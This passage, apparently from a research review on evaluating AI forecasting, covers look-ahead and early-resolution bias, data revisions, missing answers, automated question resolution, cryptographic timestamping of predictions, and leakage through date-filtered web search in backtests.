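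The paper's main figure for hindsight is much larger, at 26.4 basis points, but it measures how strongly returns follow the differences between the two models' ratings. A second model without hindsight would probably also add some information, as a second analyst would, so the figure can't all be attributed to hindsight.

Dated models are also weak. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters and score 23 to 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give 25%. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models of up to 4 billion parameters that approach ordinary models of similar size in language comprehension. These models can rate a headline, but they can't replace a leading model that searches the web and weighs evidence. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what a stronger model could predict without hindsight.

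Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to keep the strong model and suppress its later knowledge. They train one small model on the material to forget and another on the material to keep, and use the difference to adjust the large model's score for each possible next token:

adjusted score = large model + α · (keep model − forget model)

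When the forget model is the only small model likely to produce a company's name, the adjustment makes the large model less likely to produce it. In tests, this greatly reduced a Google model's recall of company mergers with almost no loss of general ability. But the adjustment can become unreliable when the small models predict an answer in a different format from the large model's, and it can't target knowledge missing from the material to forget.

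A "2015 model" may know nothing from after 2015 and still have what Koijen and Levy call technological look-ahead bias. No investor could have used it in 2015, because it uses the transformer, a design that became public in 2017, and needs computing infrastructure from the 2020s. A backtest with such a model can show that old headlines contained information that share prices didn't yet reflect, but not that anyone could have earned the simulated profit. If the model had been available then, investors' trades would probably have moved the prices sooner. Koijen and Levy avoid the problem by running their own benchmark in real time, with models that investors can already use.

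## Questions and outcomes: what gets scored, when, and against which figure

Hindsight can also affect a test after the model has answered, because the people who score it may already know some of the outcomes. Their scoring decisions can change which model ranks higher.

### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions on 1 July, all of the form "Will X happen by 31 December?" Thirty of the events happen, at an even pace over the six months. By 1 October, 15 questions have resolved as yes. None has resolved as no, because the remaining events could still happen before the deadline.

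One forecaster gives every event a probability of 90%, and another gives every event 30%, which is exactly the right rate. If the researcher scores the resolved questions on 1 October, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second gets (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. In January, with all 100 outcomes known, the scores are:

- always 90%: 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57
- always 30%: 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

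The October ranking was backwards, although neither forecaster had any information from the future.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Until the last closing date had passed, the resolved events made even this forecaster's probabilities look too low. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of them, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had closing dates after the data collection in August 2024. Including these 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann reports that this shift is statistically significant, but including them could only raise the frequency, because all 35 events had happened. The size of the shift is more informative,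 since these events made up only 1.7% of the questions.

Early scoring can favour high or low probabilities, depending on the question's wording. A question on whether a sports record will still stand on 31 December can resolve early only as no, so scoring it early favours low probabilities.

The bias is worse when most closing dates are far away. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. Any event running late would still have been among the 34 open questions, so the early resolutions don't by themselves show that forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress.

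### Waiting, or using a provisional value

The simplest remedy is to score a question only after its closing date, even if the answer was known months earlier. Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend that backtests keep only questions for which the researcher could already verify every possible answer. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one backtest dataset and 10% in another broke this rule.

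In the example, the researcher would have nothing to score until January. Lehmann prefers to solve this by asking for probabilities over time, such as one for each month. The researcher could then score every forecast for "by 30 September" on 1 October.

Another option is to score open questions against a provisional value. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues originally used the previous day's crowd forecast for open market questions, then replaced it with the outcome once the question resolved. In the example, 15 of the 85 open questions will still resolve as yes, so a well-informed crowd would give each open question a probability of 15/85, or 17.6%. The table compares using this forecast with counting open questions as no.

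| Scoring method | Always 90% | Always 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, resolved questions only | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 October, open questions counted as no | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 October, open questions scored against 17.6% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| January, all outcomes known | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Counting open questions as no favours low forecasts. The provisional values make both scores too low by 0.12, but they give the right ranking and the right gap between the forecasters. If an event has a true probability p, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

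E(f − o)² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The provisional score leaves out the second term, which is the same for every forecaster. The score works only if the crowd's forecasts are accurate and the models don't copy them.

ForecastBench seems to have stopped using provisional values in its main ranking. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code, Dominus (2026) reproduced the superforecasters' published score on market questions using only the 57 of 90 questions that had resolved. Early-resolution bias could therefore affect the ranking again, unless the organisers also exclude questions that resolved early. Dominus doesn't discuss whether they do.

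ForecastBench's questions based on data series avoid this bias because they resolve on fixed dates. But the short-range questions resolve first, so early rankings are weak evidence of how well a model makes longer-range forecasts, and they can change quickly. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one still was in April. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, called the earlier result noise. By July, 17 entries were ahead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

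### Adjusting for difficulty

To compare models that joined at different times, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain:

adjusted score = average of [(forecast − outcome)² − difficulty]

In the main ranking, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Questions based on data series have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty with a regression that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. With this regression, they can compare two forecasters who share no questions if other forecasters link them. Bastani and colleagues warn that such comparisons are less certain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, shared no questions with the superforecasters,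 who answered in July 2024.

The adjustment doesn't remove early-resolution bias. Suppose the market gave all 100 events in the example a probability of 30%. On the 15 that resolved early, the forecaster who always says 90% gets 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48 and appears far better than the market. On the full set, the same forecaster gets 0.57 − 0.21 = +0.36 and is far worse than the market.

It also favours the average entrant when the questions are hard. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average entrant's rises by only about 0.067. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score by only 0.0006, so they gained almost nothing from this effect.

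To get the published figure, the organisers add the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score and convert the result to a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index as

Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, and one who always says 50% has an index of 50. In August 2026 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of −0.0173 on market questions, and the average difficulty was 0.0769. These add up to a score of 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. In April, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The index fell because the average difficulty of the whole pool had risen by 37%, so index values are comparable only if they come from the same day.

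The square root also affects incentives. Kučinskas and colleagues initially wrote that forecasters maximise their expected index by giving their true beliefs. A reader questioned this, because on a single question the index depends on the absolute error. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 from saying 70%, but 70 from saying 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues added a note on the issue in March 2026. The incentive to exaggerate practically disappears when the index is calculated over hundreds of independent questions.

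### Figures that change after publication

Official statistics are often revised after their first release, and each published version is called a vintage. In 2001 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark introduced a data set, kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that preserves the vintages of major US series. Arunkumar and colleagues used this data set to give their statistical model only the figures available on each forecast date.

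US job growth in June 2025 shows how the choice of vintage can change which model scores better. On 3 July the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs. It revised the figure to 14,000 on 1 August, and on 5 September it reported a loss of 13,000. Suppose one model had estimated a gain of 140,000 and another a gain of 50,000. The first model is more accurate against the first release, with an error of 7,000 compared with 97,000, but the second is more accurate against the September figure, with an error of 63,000 compared with 153,000.

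Scoring against the first release tests whether a model can predict the announcement that markets react to, while a later vintage is usually a better test of whether it estimated the state of the economy accurately. The researcher has to specify the vintage before asking the question, for example "the first figure that the Bureau publishes for June". ForecastBench instead resolves questions about data series using the latest available data, so a score can change after a question appears settled.

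Questions about changes need extra care because the starting figure may also be revised. On 1 August the Bureau reported that employment had grown by 73,000 in July, but it also cut its earlier figures for growth in May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. The new July level was therefore 185,000 below the June level published a month earlier. The question "Will employment rise in July?" would resolve as no if a researcher compared the new July level with the old June level, but as yes if both levels came from the August release.

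Companies can also revise their published accounts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, so researchers should save the figure they need on the day it comes out.

### Cancelled questions and missing answers

Organisers annul a question, which means that nobody gets a score for it, if they can't establish the answer or the wording turns out to be ambiguous. This does little harm if the reason has nothing to do with the forecasts. Suppose organisers annul 4% of the questions and one model leads by 0.015 on the rest. The other model would have won on the full set only if its average score on the annulled questions was better by more than

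0.96 × 0.015 / 0.04 = 0.36

Annulling ambiguous questions is unlikely to favour one model by chance. It is more likely to do so if the person who decides which questions to annul can see the forecasts, because a flaw in the wording is easiest to notice when a favoured model has lost. Organisers can prevent this by hiding the forecasts from that person. They should also publish the annulled questions, with the reasons and the forecasts, so that readers can rescore them.

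Missing answers are more likely to bias a ranking because they differ between models. A model may refuse to answer, run out of time or give an answer the software can't extract a number from. Suppose a model gives accurate probabilities of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half. Its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, or 0.165 overall. If all its answers on the harder half fail and the researcher drops them, its expected score improves to 0.09.

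Replacing each missing answer with 0.5 removes this advantage. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, while an accurate probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never higher than 0.25. Skipping a question therefore can't improve the expected score of a model with accurate probabilities. According to Dominus, ForecastBench now does this, and it ranks only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. The score then depends partly on how often a model fails to answer. A model that would average 0.10 but fails on 5% of the questions gets 0.1075. Researchers should therefore report the number of failures for each model and also compare models on the questions they all answered.

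Bots could skip questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Two bots had averages good enough for the top five, but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so they came 41st and 21st. Ranking by total reduces the role of luck, but it also rewards bots for answering more questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on 228 questions and finished behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 on 293. A bot can still gain by skipping questions on which it is likely to do worse than the other bots, because a skipped question adds zero and a bad answer subtracts points.

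### Letting models write and resolve the questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can both write and resolve forecasting questions. Even with AI help, an expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully by hand, so resolving all 1,499 of their questions that way would have taken about 325 hours.

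Models with web search drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other models checked whether each draft was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the agents disagreed.

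An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. Three had to be annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Four of the automatic resolutions were wrong, two because they gave the wrong answer and two because the question should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound (95% interval 91.6% to 98.9%) and about 95% of the resolutions were correct (90.2% to 98.4%).

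The sample is too small to establish their conclusion that their questions are better than those on Metaculus. Metaculus organisers have historically annulled about 8% of questions, a rate that falls inside their own interval. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of their questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

The resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, but about 45 needed annulling if the sample is representative. All five annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues say that Gemini tends to rely on search extracts without checking whether the question allows that source.

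Random mistakes in resolution mostly shrink the differences between models. If a share e of the outcomes is reversed at random, and a model's forecasts are on average a distance m from the truth, its Brier score rises by

e(1 − 2m)

With 2% of outcomes reversed, the score rises by 0.012 for a model with m = 0.20 and by 0.006 for a weaker one with m = 0.35.

Judging mistakes matter more when they favour one model. Gemini 3 Pro was the main judge in this test and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the judge and the forecaster share a false belief, the forecaster gets credit for it. But if 2% of the answers were wrong, Gemini would have needed an average Brier advantage of 0.75 on those questions to account for its whole lead, so it probably deserved first place. If the scores were closer, the test would need a judge from a different developer.

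The automatic resolver had the most trouble with questions about databases and about obscure events that may not have happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because the list can change without any news reports.

Websites can also change between the closing date and the day somebody checks them. Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website by 31 December. Gemini looked at the page in January, found a "last updated" date from the right period and answered without checking further. Depending on the prompt, Opus either looked up archived copies from that period or recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question.

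## Timestamps: proving when a prediction was made

A saved web page lets other people check an outcome. They also need a way to check the prediction, because a researcher who knows the outcome could edit a stored answer or backdate a new one.

How much a timestamp proves depends on who controls it. The times in a researcher's own log can help find mistakes, such as a late query, but the researcher could have changed them, so a sceptical reader needs a record that somebody else keeps.

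| Timestamp | What it shows | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own log | When the software ran, according to its own clock | The researcher |
| Provider's response time | When the provider's server handled the request | The researcher, if the response has no signature |
| Version-control commit | What changed in a file, and in what order | The author, who can set the date |
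| Public post | That a text was online by a certain time | The website, or the author if the site hides edits |
| Registry entry | That somebody filed a plan or forecast by a certain time | The registry's operator |
| Signed timestamp (RFC 3161) | That a file existed before a certain time | The authority that signs it, or a thief with its key |
| Hash in a public blockchain | That a file existed before the network added a certain block | Practically nobody, but the time is imprecise |

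Researchers sometimes call a private record preregistration. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses a more careful term, "local prospective lock", for plans its team dated on its own computers, and reserves "preregistration" for public records held by others.

*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) also froze its plan on the team's own machines, on 13 October 2026, after all five price spikes in the test period had happened and the prices were public. The paper acknowledges that readers have to trust the team's records as evidence that nobody had looked at those prices. An outside timestamp from 13 October wouldn't have helped, because it couldn't show what the team had looked at. Readers only need to know that when the timestamp comes after the outcome is public.

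*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes evaluation rules stored in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, with an automatic check for edits at every commit. This protects well against accidental changes, but it doesn't prove when the rules were written, because whoever makes a commit can give it any date and can rewrite the history before publishing it. The time when a hosting site received the commit is better evidence. A public repository like the one Chen and Pu keep can therefore support a claim about timing, but only for scores uploaded before the market opened.

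For a signed timestamp, the researcher sends a short fingerprint of the file to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both to create a token. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets the rules. The authority never sees the file, and it must leave the requester's name out of the token. A token can also state its accuracy, which matters close to a deadline. If it gives 9:29:59 with an accuracy of two seconds, the authority may have created it at 9:30:01, after the US market opened.

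A blockchain removes the need to trust one authority, but it is slower than a signed timestamp. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines the fingerprints of many files into one and records that in the Bitcoin blockchain. This can take hours, and a block's stated time can be off by an hour or two. That is accurate enough for a football forecast made the day before the match, but a stock prediction made at 9:00 for a 9:30 opening needs a signed timestamp. Using both is sensible because a stolen key or an expired certificate doesn't affect the blockchain record.

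### Committing to a prediction without showing it

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Researchers can therefore prove later what they predicted without revealing it now. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) do this in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* for the next eruption of an underwater volcano off Oregon. By November 2026 they had published the hashes of twelve forecasts in successive versions of a document on a public archive. They will release the forecasts themselves after the eruption.

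For a language model's prediction, the procedure is:

1. The researcher puts the prompt, the full answer, the model's name, the search log and a long random string into one file.
2. The researcher computes the file's hash, c = SHA-256(file).
3. Before the outcome window opens, the researcher publishes c and gets an outside timestamp for it.
4. Once the outcome is known, the researcher releases the file, including the random string.
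5. Anyone can compute the hash of the released file and compare it with c. If the two match, the file hasn't changed since the timestamp.

The random string stops other people from guessing the contents. If the file contained only the word "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Longer forecasts can be guessable too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark in which AI agents forecast about seven prediction markets per round and publish their hashes on a blockchain. If an agent rounds its probabilities to the nearest 5%, it has 21 choices per market, and the number of possible forecasts is

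21⁷ ≈ 1.8 billion

A graphics card can hash that many in seconds, so a rival could work out the forecast before the deadline and copy it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prevent this by adding 32 random bytes, which multiplies the number of possibilities by about 10⁷⁷. Lei and colleagues don't mention a random string, but they hash long documents full of diagnostics, which would be very hard to guess.

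Random strings also let a forecaster reveal part of a prediction. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, sealed lists of twenty biomedical topics that a commercial detector predicts will grow quickly. In the two newest lists, each position has its own random string and hash, so Gracia can reveal one topic without revealing the others. Without the random strings, a reader could guess a topic and its data, then check the guess against the published hashes.

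The file should also contain the forecaster's name. The hash in Foresight Arena covers the round number, the forecasts and the random string, but not the agent's identity. A rival could therefore copy another agent's hash before the deadline without knowing the forecast, wait for that agent to reveal it, and then reveal the same one. Both agents would get the same score unless the benchmark's software rejects duplicate hashes.

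### What the file can't prove about itself

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. Gracia dates each list 30 June of a given year, the last day of data it is supposed to use, but sealed the first five lists fourteen to fifteen months later. The outcomes depend on how many papers appear in 2028 or 2029 and were still unknown at that point, so these are real predictions. But the timestamps can't prove that the detector ignored papers published between 30 June and the sealing. Gracia discloses the delay and cut it to about three months for the sixth list.

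A timestamp also doesn't show when the model wrote the text, as *TimeMark* (2026) points out. This rarely matters in a nowcasting test, because a model that answered before the timestamp had less information available.

A bigger gap is that a timestamp doesn't prove where the answer came from. A researcher can write "GPT-5.5" above an answer from another model or a person, and the file will still match its hash. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) shows how much careful records can establish. The trial tested whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Panossian sealed the plan at 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026. At 19:28, the US standards agency NIST published the random number used to assign the formats. Like the outcome in a nowcasting test, that number didn't exist when the plan was sealed.

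Panossian also hashed all 320 requests as a set and had the hash timestamped before sending any. The time the provider gave for each response had to fall in a later second than this timestamp. But Panossian acknowledges that a dishonest researcher could have sent other requests and hidden them, because the provider doesn't sign its responses. A signature covering the model's name, the prompt, the answer and the time would make false labels much harder to produce, though it wouldn't show how many requests the researcher had made.

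With an open-weight model, the researcher can include a hash of the weights and the settings for the random draws. Others can then run the same weights on the stored input and check whether they get the same answer, although hardware differences may change some words. For closed models, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses a mathematical proof that would let the provider show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them.

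The search log has the same limitation. The hash shows that nobody has changed the log since it was hashed, but the researcher's software wrote the log and could have left out pages the model read.

A forecast can have detailed records and still be a backtest. The 6,269 records behind *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) include a forecast time, stored data versions and file hashes. But the team generated the language models' forecasts retrospectively and warns that the records don't show the forecasts were made live. In such a data set, "forecast time" means the simulated date of the forecast, not the date when the model produced it.

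### One perfect forecast out of 1,024

Someone could fake a perfect record on ten yes-or-no questions by timestamping every possible sequence of answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. The person writes each one into its own file, adds a random string, and gets a valid timestamp for the file's hash. Once the outcomes are known, the person reveals the file that is right on all ten questions and keeps the other 1,023 hidden.

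The revealed file existed before the outcomes and nobody has changed it since, so it passes every check. The person needed no skill to produce it, but a reader who thinks it was the only prediction will be impressed, because a single random guess has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being perfect.

Asking for a single published hash doesn't solve the problem, because the person can combine the 1,024 hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and OpenTimestamps combines its users' files in a similar way. Ten additional hashes are enough to prove that any one file was part of the original set, and the rest can stay hidden. Readers should therefore ask to see everything that a researcher's hash covers.

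Gracia's public timestamps can't show whether alternative predictions were hidden, though there is no sign that any were. The timestamp is for a list of hashes that Gracia keeps private, and outsiders can check the list's contents only under an agreement. Gracia says that withdrawn predictions stay in the record and are declared in later lists.

A limit of one entry per participant is also weak if people can register more than once. Foresight Arena allows each agent one commitment per round, but any blockchain address can register as an agent, and the organisers' relay service pays the transaction fees. One person with 2⁷ = 128 addresses could cover every combination of answers to seven yes-or-no questions, and one address would get a perfect Brier score of 0 for the round. The person could then advertise only that address, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's claim that an agent's track record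 "cannot be falsified or selectively reported" may hold for a single address but doesn't hold for a person with many.

A longer record gives much better protection. Foresight Arena plans about 350 predictions per agent, and nobody could submit all 2³⁵⁰ possible combinations. If 1,024 addresses guessed at random on 350 yes-or-no questions with even odds, the luckiest would probably get about 59% right. That is far from perfect, but it would still look like skill to someone who didn't know about the other 1,023 addresses. Foresight Arena has not yet reported results for real agents. Its first results come from a simulation, although the paper's introduction says they come from blockchain records.

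Selective disclosure doesn't require bad intentions. A researcher might try 20 prompts on ten questions and report the best one. If every prompt produced independent random guesses, the chance that at least one got eight or more right would be

1 − (1 − 56/1024)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

Gracia measured this effect in a backtest of the topic detector. Lists drawn at random from the candidates averaged 26.7 fast-growing topics in 120 places. Gracia then shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best result from all the methods tried during development. The best result from chance alone was as high as 47.

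### Announcing the number and the schedule

Researchers can prevent this by registering a plan for the whole test before it begins. The plan should give the number of questions, the models and prompts, the number of answers per question, the times of the requests and the scoring rule. The researchers then publish every prediction. Anyone who tried the trick with 1,024 files would have to publish all 1,024 predictions, and readers would expect one of them to be perfect.

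The plan should also give any unopened hash the worst possible Brier score, 1. Replacing a missing answer with 0.5 is reasonable when a model fails to respond, but a researcher who knows the outcome could abuse that rule by leaving the hashes of bad forecasts unopened. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, and hiding it would improve the score to 0.25.

Lei and colleagues follow much of this advice. They announced roughly monthly forecasts, list all earlier hashes in every new version, and promise to publish the failures too, so a forecast they never released would leave an obvious gap. But "roughly monthly" gives them some freedom over timing. The list has no forecast between 8 September and 1 November 2026, and then has two within a week. They also plan to develop the criteria for a successful forecast after they release the documents. The hashes will stop them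 from changing a forecast, but unless they publish the criteria now, they could still choose a definition of success that suits it.

*TS-Arena* (2026), a live benchmark for models that extrapolate energy data, has a stricter timetable. It opens rounds at fixed, public times. For data that arrive every 15 minutes, the submission window lasts 14 minutes, and the platform rejects anything later. Readers still have to trust the operator's clock and database. The operator could strengthen the record by publishing a hash of all submissions when each window closes.

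An accurate timestamp doesn't show that a model forecast an outcome if the outcome was already public. One TS-Arena round covers day-ahead electricity prices from a German data service, and its window opens at 14:00 UTC. In Germany, a noon auction sets prices for the whole next day, and the results are online by early afternoon. If the forecast period started at 14:15 UTC, every German price in the next 24 hours would already be public. To test forecasting, the round's forecast period has to start after the last published price.

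A registered test can also go wrong and need restarting. Panossian abandoned three sealed attempts before the one that counted. In the second, the computer went to sleep 29 minutes before NIST published the random number. The third collected all 320 responses, but a check then showed that the next step couldn't run. Panossian wrote and timestamped an explanation of each failure before starting the next attempt, so readers needn't wonder whether the abandoned attempts had produced unwelcome results.

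For a test that runs every night, a chain of hashes makes deletions visible. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a research log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Removing or editing one night's record breaks every later link. The owner could still privately rebuild the entire chain, so the newest hash has to go to an outside timestamping service every night.

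### What to record

A usable record of one prediction contains:

- the exact question, the source that will settle it and the closing time
- the full prompt and settings, including whether search was on
- the model name requested, the version the provider reported and the response's ID
- the scheduled request time, the actual request time, and the times when the last page and the answer arrived, all in UTC
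- the searches and the text of the pages
- the raw answer, the probability taken from it and any corrections
- all failed and repeated requests
- the random string, the hash and the outside timestamp
- the outcome, the version of the source and the time it became public

Tests need to record when each request was actually sent, because this can differ from the scheduled time. In the World Cup test, Schröder and colleagues aimed to send one set of requests 24 hours before each match, and their software checked every 15 minutes for requests that were due. For three of the 104 matches, the requests missed the target by more than 90 minutes. Because the researchers had stored both the scheduled and actual times, they could leave out those matches and show that the benefit of search barely changed, from 0.0228 to 0.0217.

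Their archive has most of the fields on the list and also keeps failed requests, including all 668 errors from the 1,248 requests to one additional model, Claude Fable 5. The timestamp is the weak point, because Schröder and colleagues hashed the database only after the results were in. The public data file is dated 21 July 2026, two days after the final. The hash can show that nobody has changed the data since then, but readers have to trust the team's server for evidence that the forecasts came before the matches. Any copies of the public website saved before kickoff could provide independent evidence.

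Foresight Arena's blockchain record is hard to falsify, but the hash covers little more than the probabilities. The agents' explanations are optional and are kept in ordinary cloud storage, and nothing in the hash identifies the model, the prompt or the pages the model read. Unlike the others, TS-Arena stores a history of its data, which researchers can use to reconstruct the figures available at any given moment, before later corrections.

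## Repeating a test later: date filters, stored pages and replayed news

A good record lets other people check a forecast but not repeat the test. Suppose a researcher ran a live test in September and wants to know in December how a newer model would have done. The search tool now returns reports of the outcomes, and it no longer returns everything it did in September. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents search the open web for outcomes that were already known. The agents still missed some of them, partly because websites had deleted pages or put them behind paywalls. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model that answered in September.

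Repeating a test with new questions is slow. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, says in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a developer who changes a prompt during a live tournament has to wait a few months to learn whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the rival bots have changed too. With stored questions and web pages, the company gets 1,907 scored forecasts within hours for about $2,000.

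### Searching today's web with a date limit

The easiest way to recreate a past search is to search today's web and limit the results to pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set each cutoff to the day the question opened. A model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the team fetched about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated every page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the cutoff) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

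About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff. On Google, at least one page contained a major later clue for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, these figures were 81% and 55%.

Rates per question are sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because each question has about 100 pages. If the judge wrongly gave the top rating to one page in 200, the share of questions with at least one false alarm would be

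1 − 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.39

That is close to the 41% observed on Google. People who checked the judge's ratings of 134 pages agreed with them fairly well, but the sample is too small to rule out such a low error rate.

The forecasting test is better evidence that many of the leaks are real. El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the top rating, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast them from different sets of pages:

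| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The drop from 0.24 to 0.11 shows that leaks can have a large effect, but it overstates their effect on a typical backtest. The team chose only questions with a revealing page, and a real forecaster would have had to find the few leaking pages among dozens of others. The judge also had access to the outcome, so it may have rated some legitimate pages highly just because they supported that outcome.

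El Lahib and colleagues describe four routes by which later information gets past the filter:

1. Websites update pages without changing their address or original date. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023.
2. An old page can display new headlines. A 2016 article on the same subject had a box of related articles that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
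3. Something missing from a page can give away the answer. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that listed no war.
4. The date on a page can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

A stricter date check would catch the first two if it covered every part of the page. It would do little about the third, which can occur even when every sentence on the page was written before the cutoff.

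Leakage also grows as questions age. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. If two teams backtest the same questions a year apart, the later team will therefore face more leakage, and its score will probably be more inflated.

But a leak doesn't have to take years to develop. Tao and colleagues recorded search results for open questions in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches once the outcomes were known. They ran two queries for each of 60 questions, with and without a date limit. A judge that knew the outcomes counted the questions for which the answer was nearly explicit in the results, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the date-limited results.

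| Search results | Answer revealed, no date limit | Answer revealed, date limit | Brier score, date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

With the results that Tavily had returned live, the judge flagged 10% of the questions and the model scored 0.224. The flagged cases mostly involved information that was already public, or mistakes by the judge. This comparison, which the larger study lacks, shows that false alarms can't explain most of the leakage. It also shows that a backtest can be badly misleading, because the model scored 0.080 with Exa, far better than the 0.176 that prediction markets scored on the full set of questions.

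The services failed in different ways. Exa removed every page dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Serper returned some pages that it had itself dated after the cutoff. Dropping all undated pages would be safer but would discard most of the documents that Tao and colleagues recorded, since only 37% had a date.

### Rankings and questions shaped by hindsight

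Even if every page were unchanged and correctly dated, today's search engine would choose which pages to show first. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology was prominent in the results. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model that receives such results learns which parts of the past will matter later.

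These examples are suggestive, but nobody can compare them with what Google would have returned in 2018. A filter can't solve the problem because each page may be fine on its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older search model or a simple method that only counts matching words, though they accept that either may return much worse results.

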